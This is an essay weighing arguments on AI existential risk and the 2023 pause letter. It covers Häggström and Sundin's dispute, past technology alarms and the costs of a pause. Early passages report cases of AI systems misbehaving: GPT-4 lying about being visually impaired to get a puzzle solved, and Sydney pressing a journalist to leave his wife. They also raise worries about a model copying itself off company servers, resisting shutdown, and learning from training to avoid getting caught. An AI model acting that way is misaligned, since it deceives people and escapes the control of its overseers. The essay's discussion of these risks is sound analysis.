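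The cases available to Häggström in 2023 were small. In 2022 Google's language model LaMDA convinced Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, that it was conscious and suffering, and he put it in touch with a lawyer. The next year Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and unsuccessfully urged him to leave his wife. In a test that OpenAI reported, GPT-4 offered a person money to solve a picture puzzle of the kind websites use to block bots. When the person jokingly asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be visually impaired.

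Häggström himself calls most of these incidents isolated and harmless. They show that a chatbot can deceive people and that some people are easy to influence. But incidents involving one lawyer and a solved puzzle fall far short of defeating humanity, so they don't refute Kelly's argument.

The dispute is then about whether an AI would try. Andreessen thinks the idea is superstition, because an AI is mathematics and code, and evolution hasn't shaped it to fight for survival as it has animals. Others reply that an AI doesn't need a survival instinct, since almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on. Jan Leike, who worked on controlling advanced AI at OpenAI, therefore worried about a model that copies itself to a server outside the company. Somebody would then have to find every copy. Companies also usually train a model, then test it and then release it, an order that depends on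 the model staying on their servers until the tests are over.

This reply depends on AI systems having goals they pursue across many situations. A sceptic can object that a language model only predicts the next word. Häggström says this objection confuses what developers train a model for with what the model then does. Evolution selected people for having many descendants, yet people invented contraception. The comparison shows that training for one thing can produce something that pursues another, but not that training produces dangerous goals, or even stable ones.

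After the first round of training, developers try to correct bad behavior by having people judge the model's answers and adjusting the model towards the answers they like. Häggström sees two problems with this. First, it makes bad behavior rare without removing it, and a system able to destroy humanity has to refrain every time. Second, the judges must be able to recognise a bad answer. No human judge can be sure that 100,000 lines of code contain no trap, so the training may teach the model to avoid getting caught. Both problems become more serious as models become more capable, so good behavior in today's chatbots is only weak evidence that a superintelligence would behave well.

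Häggström has also used a thought experiment about Lex Luthor, Superman's enemy, and he and Sundin have quarrelled over it. In *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, Häggström complained that Sundin's Quillette article continued to "grossly misrepresent" the experiment's point, even though they had exchanged long and tedious emails about it in December 2023. He did not explain the experiment again there, so the complaint alone does not show who was right.

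The computer scientist Cal Newport appears to agree with Sundin about superintelligence, judging by the title of his *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the language-model companies, but he believes their faith in superintelligence drives much of their irresponsible behavior. His example is an attack involving the AI company Hugging Face, which he considers typical of the harm to fear in the near future. If he is right, people trying to build a superintelligence can do damage even if nobody ever succeeds.

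By contrast, Häggström's *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026) calls AI development the greatest single risk factor for the rest of the 2020s. Some of the people developing AI are just as worried. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", as Axios reported. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and added that the company still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

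## Is the alarm a technology panic that costs more than it saves?

Sundin had an explanation for warnings like Coxon's and Hubinger's more than three years before the two gave them. He argues that pessimists produce the most rhetoric about a new technology, the media amplify it, and few people answer it. He thinks the fear then grows out of proportion to the danger, and that this has happened with AI.

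The uproar of September 2026 fits part of this account. Axios reported that Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views on X. Within about two days, according to Fortune (2026), Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But the pessimists this time had built AI for a living, and they met plenty of opposition. Many dismissed Hubinger's post as a blunder, or as fear marketing by a company about to go public.

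Sundin also describes how fear spreads, but it would spread in much the same way if the danger were real, because newspapers would report that too. To show that this alarm is exaggerated, he has to rely on the record of earlier alarms.

### What earlier alarms can show

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists past predictions of the kind this argument relies on. People expected nuclear war, pollution, dwindling resources, overpopulation and global warming to end civilization, but none has. The article concludes that the "demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", but adds that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

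A record of false alarms should lower anyone's starting estimate of the chance that the next alarm is right. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how far. If something has failed to happen *n* times in a row, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at 1/(*n* + 2). Twenty false alarms give 1/22, or about 4.5%, which happens to be close to the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. Getting down to one in a thousand would take 998 false alarms. The rule treats all alarms as alike, so 4.5% shouldn't be used as an estimate for AI. But the rule does show that a couple of dozen false alarms don't make the chance of a real one negligible.

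The fact that every earlier extinction alarm was false is weaker evidence that the current one is false than it looks, because if any of them had come true, nobody would be here to count them.

Some past alarms support Sundin's argument and others count against it. Overpopulation is probably his best example. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Plant breeders developed better wheat and rice, and famine on that scale never came. Technology did more than restraint to solve the problem. The fear itself did great harm, because it helped to inspire China's one-child policy and a campaign in India in which officials sterilised millions of people, many of them under coercion.

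The ozone layer is a good case for the other side. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now recovering. Anyone who looks only at the outcome could mistake the warning for a false alarm. Nuclear war is harder to classify. It hasn't happened, but the bombs work, and fear of them is one reason leaders have been careful.

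Sundin himself recalled on the AIAW Podcast that the steam engine moved people from farms into factories, where the work was dangerous and badly paid. The workers complained, formed unions and changed the terms of their work. He told the story to show that a new era needs new kinds of leaders, but it is also an example of people making a technology better by taking a danger seriously.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares use history to argue the opposite. Ethics Unwrapped, a website at the University of Texas, quotes their book as saying that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored. They can list examples as easily as Sundin can. Which list AI belongs on depends on how the danger is supposed to work, and in that respect AI differs from everything Palladium mentions. The argument behind the pause letter is about a system that might look for ways around the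 people trying to control it, which pollution doesn't do, so the earlier alarms offer little guidance on whether the argument is right.

### What Tegmark said on the radio

Sundin calls Tegmark a "doomsday prophet", and his main evidence is Tegmark's talk on *Sommar*, a Swedish public radio programme, on 1 August 2023. In Quillette, he quoted Tegmark as saying that the AI that people are trying to build "will probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Sundin commented that Tegmark gave no caveats and no "10 percent risk", just "the promise of certain doom".

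The quotation is genuine, and Häggström, who replied in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, accepts the translation but objects to the comment. Tegmark said "antagligen", which means "probably" and does not express certainty. Less than half a minute later, he asked what people can do today to change direction towards a more hopeful future. He then compared humanity to a child who cycles over a cliff despite repeated warnings, and said that if we avoid the cliff, our future can become much better than our past. He was therefore treating disaster as avoidable.

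So "certain doom" and "no ifs or buts" are both wrong. But Sundin has a point about the missing 10%, which Häggström passes over. "Probably" normally means more than 50%. That spring Tegmark had publicised a survey in which half the respondents saw a risk of 10% or more. Now he was telling a mass audience something far more frightening, as his own belief and without a number. He didn't describe a good future in detail until nearly 55 minutes into the programme, so a listener who switched off after two minutes would have remembered roughly what Sundin remembers.

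Tegmark warns of AI doom, but he also believes that a superintelligence under human control would lift everyone out of poverty and stabilise the climate. Sundin, though the optimist of the two, expects less from AI on poverty. He thinks it can't end hunger, because the cause is bad government.

Häggström accuses Sundin of lying and of counting on readers who don't know Swedish. The text alone doesn't show whether he is right. Two years later, speaking from memory, Sundin told the podcast that Tegmark had killed all of humanity in the first 60 seconds of the talk. The sentence came after a minute and a half, but Sundin's account suggests that he may honestly have heard the talk this way. Häggström doesn't report his opponent's views carefully either. Answering a reader under the same post, he places Sundin in a camp that wants to speed up AI no matter what and with no thought of safety, although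 Sundin accepts shared safety protocols.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out everything else?

Sundin thinks the radio talk does harm because frightening people about AI draws their attention away from what it can do for them. Researchers have studied a related claim, usually made by people much gloomier about AI than he is, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday because AI poses risks today.

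*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Critics say that such talk brings hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, directs discussion towards the future and makes politicians write laws for AI systems that don't exist yet. The paper considers whether each effect occurs, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. In one of its examples, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because he feared it would hinder innovation. The paper finds the distraction claim "largely unsupported" but allows that some trade-offs are possible, since removing bias from training data may do nothing about a system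 with the wrong goals.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is hardly neutral. Swoboda and colleagues published the paper in a scholarly journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*, but it is a philosophical analysis with examples, and a few well-chosen laws can't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. In the first study, the doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern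 about present harms. The second study found a possible reduction, a drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in how serious people thought those harms would be, but the third and largest study did not find this effect.

This is good evidence against the editorial in *Nature*, but it doesn't test Sundin's version. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate AI's benefits, and on average participants thought benefits more likely than existential disasters. But the article doesn't report a test of whether the doomsday headlines changed those ratings. The data are public, so somebody could check. Even then, reading five headlines is much milder exposure than an hour of Tegmark's arguments, and the ratings don't measure whether people decide to use AI.

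Other evidence suggests that talk of extinction moves people less than Sundin fears. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote this ten months before Coxon's post, which may have changed how people respond. Sundin's own experience on the AI Commission also gives his case little support. He said the organisations that kept waiting for something weren't against using AI, so the delay seems to have been due more to Swedish bureaucracy than to fear.

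### The price of a pause

The case is different if the alarm leads to a halt. Sundin's counter-letter, "Pause AI Doomster Pessimism", imitates the form of the pause letter but calls on its writers to pause their pessimism. It describes five areas in which AI can benefit people, to show what a halt would put at risk.

He also argues that the uncertainty and lost funding from a six-month pause in training would do damage lasting much longer than six months. This limited claim is plausible. Investors can plan around a delay with a known end, but the letter asked for a pause of "at least six months", as Aguirre (2024) recalls in *The Pause Letter*. Häggström told GU Journal right after signing that a pause was of course not enough, and that the aim was to get the right people to stop developing these systems so that legislation could catch up. Anyone considering an investment in a new AI company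 in April 2023 would have had reason to worry that the pause might last years. A small company can run out of cash and lose its engineers to other jobs while it waits.

But the letter only concerned systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies could have kept selling GPT-4, and schools and hospitals could have kept learning to use it. The alarm alone didn't scare investors away. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. The critics in *Nature* think that talk of doom attracts money, the reverse of Sundin's worry, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for that claim either.

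Sundin's other views make it harder to believe that a six-month pause would do lasting damage. He said on the podcast that if language models hit a technical wall, getting past it might take a few years, but that this "doesn't matter" because the great breakthrough has already happened. If AI development can recover from a technical delay of a few years, it should also be able to recover from a deliberate delay of six months. He could answer that engineers are eager to solve technical problems, while a political ban would discourage them from working. That may be true, but his argument would then depend on how discouraged they would get, and he would need evidence about that.

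Steven Pinker, whose optimism Sundin shares, answers the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer with "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues quote this line and class it as a version of the "checkpoints" argument, which holds that humanity will have several chances to stop before anything terrible happens. They also point out that the pause letter was an attempt to use one of those chances. The argument works only if somebody is willing to stop.

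### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine a taxi ride with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver suggests jumping the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström thinks the companies building advanced AI are in the driver's position, but haven't asked the people whose lives they are risking.

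He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody knows the probability of disaster with AI, and there is vastly more to gain than five minutes and vastly more to lose than four lives. He thinks these differences only strengthen the case for restraint, but that conclusion is too hasty, because delay can also cause deaths. Suppose that one of the passengers is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the other side of the canal. A 1% risk to four people means 0.04 deaths on average, so if the delay raises the patient's risk of dying by more than about four percentage points, jumping saves lives on average. Sundin sees AI this way because he thinks about the people it might cure.

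It is possible to do the same sum for a pause. The numbers are only an illustration. If delay costs one million lives, and about eight billion people would die in a catastrophe, the pause breaks even when it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 percentage points.

That is one chance in 8,000. Larger losses from delay require a larger reduction:

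| What the delay costs | Lives | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An assumed round number | 1 million | 0.0125 percentage points |
| Six months of all deaths from cancer | about 5 million | 0.06 percentage points |
| Six months of all deaths in the world | about 30 million | 0.4 percentage points |
| Five years of all deaths in the world | about 300 million | 3.75 percentage points |

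The last two rows assume that AI would otherwise have abolished death, which not even Tegmark promises, so they are upper limits. They still show why Sundin's argument depends on the damage lasting. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a pause that leads to a million deaths saves as many lives as it loses if it removes one four-hundredth of that risk. A pause that sets medicine back as far as the last row would have to remove three quarters of the risk, which no six-month pause is likely to do.

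Sundin would probably answer that nobody can know how much a pause reduces the risk. This is an inference from his other arguments, but it would be a strong reply. One chance in 8,000 is far too small to measure. A pause could have no effect if the laboratories waited six months and then carried on as before. It could even increase the risk if less careful developers used the time to catch up. But the objection also applies to his own claim about the harm of delay, because nobody knows how many people would die as a result of waiting six months, or whether anyone would.

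Häggström is also wary of such calculations. He calculates that a new model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't condemn such a model on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything. He bases his case on his belief that the actual risk is well above 10%. He wants the companies to show that the risk is small before they release anything. Sundin puts the burden of proof on the people calling for a halt, and wants them to show that the risk is large.

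The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, since AI might save humanity from other disasters. Häggström says some people may find this shockingly high. He doesn't give a figure of his own, but he warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

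All these sums hold only if a pause would happen. Tegmark told The Guardian six months after the letter that he had never expected it to halt the race. He felt that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone".
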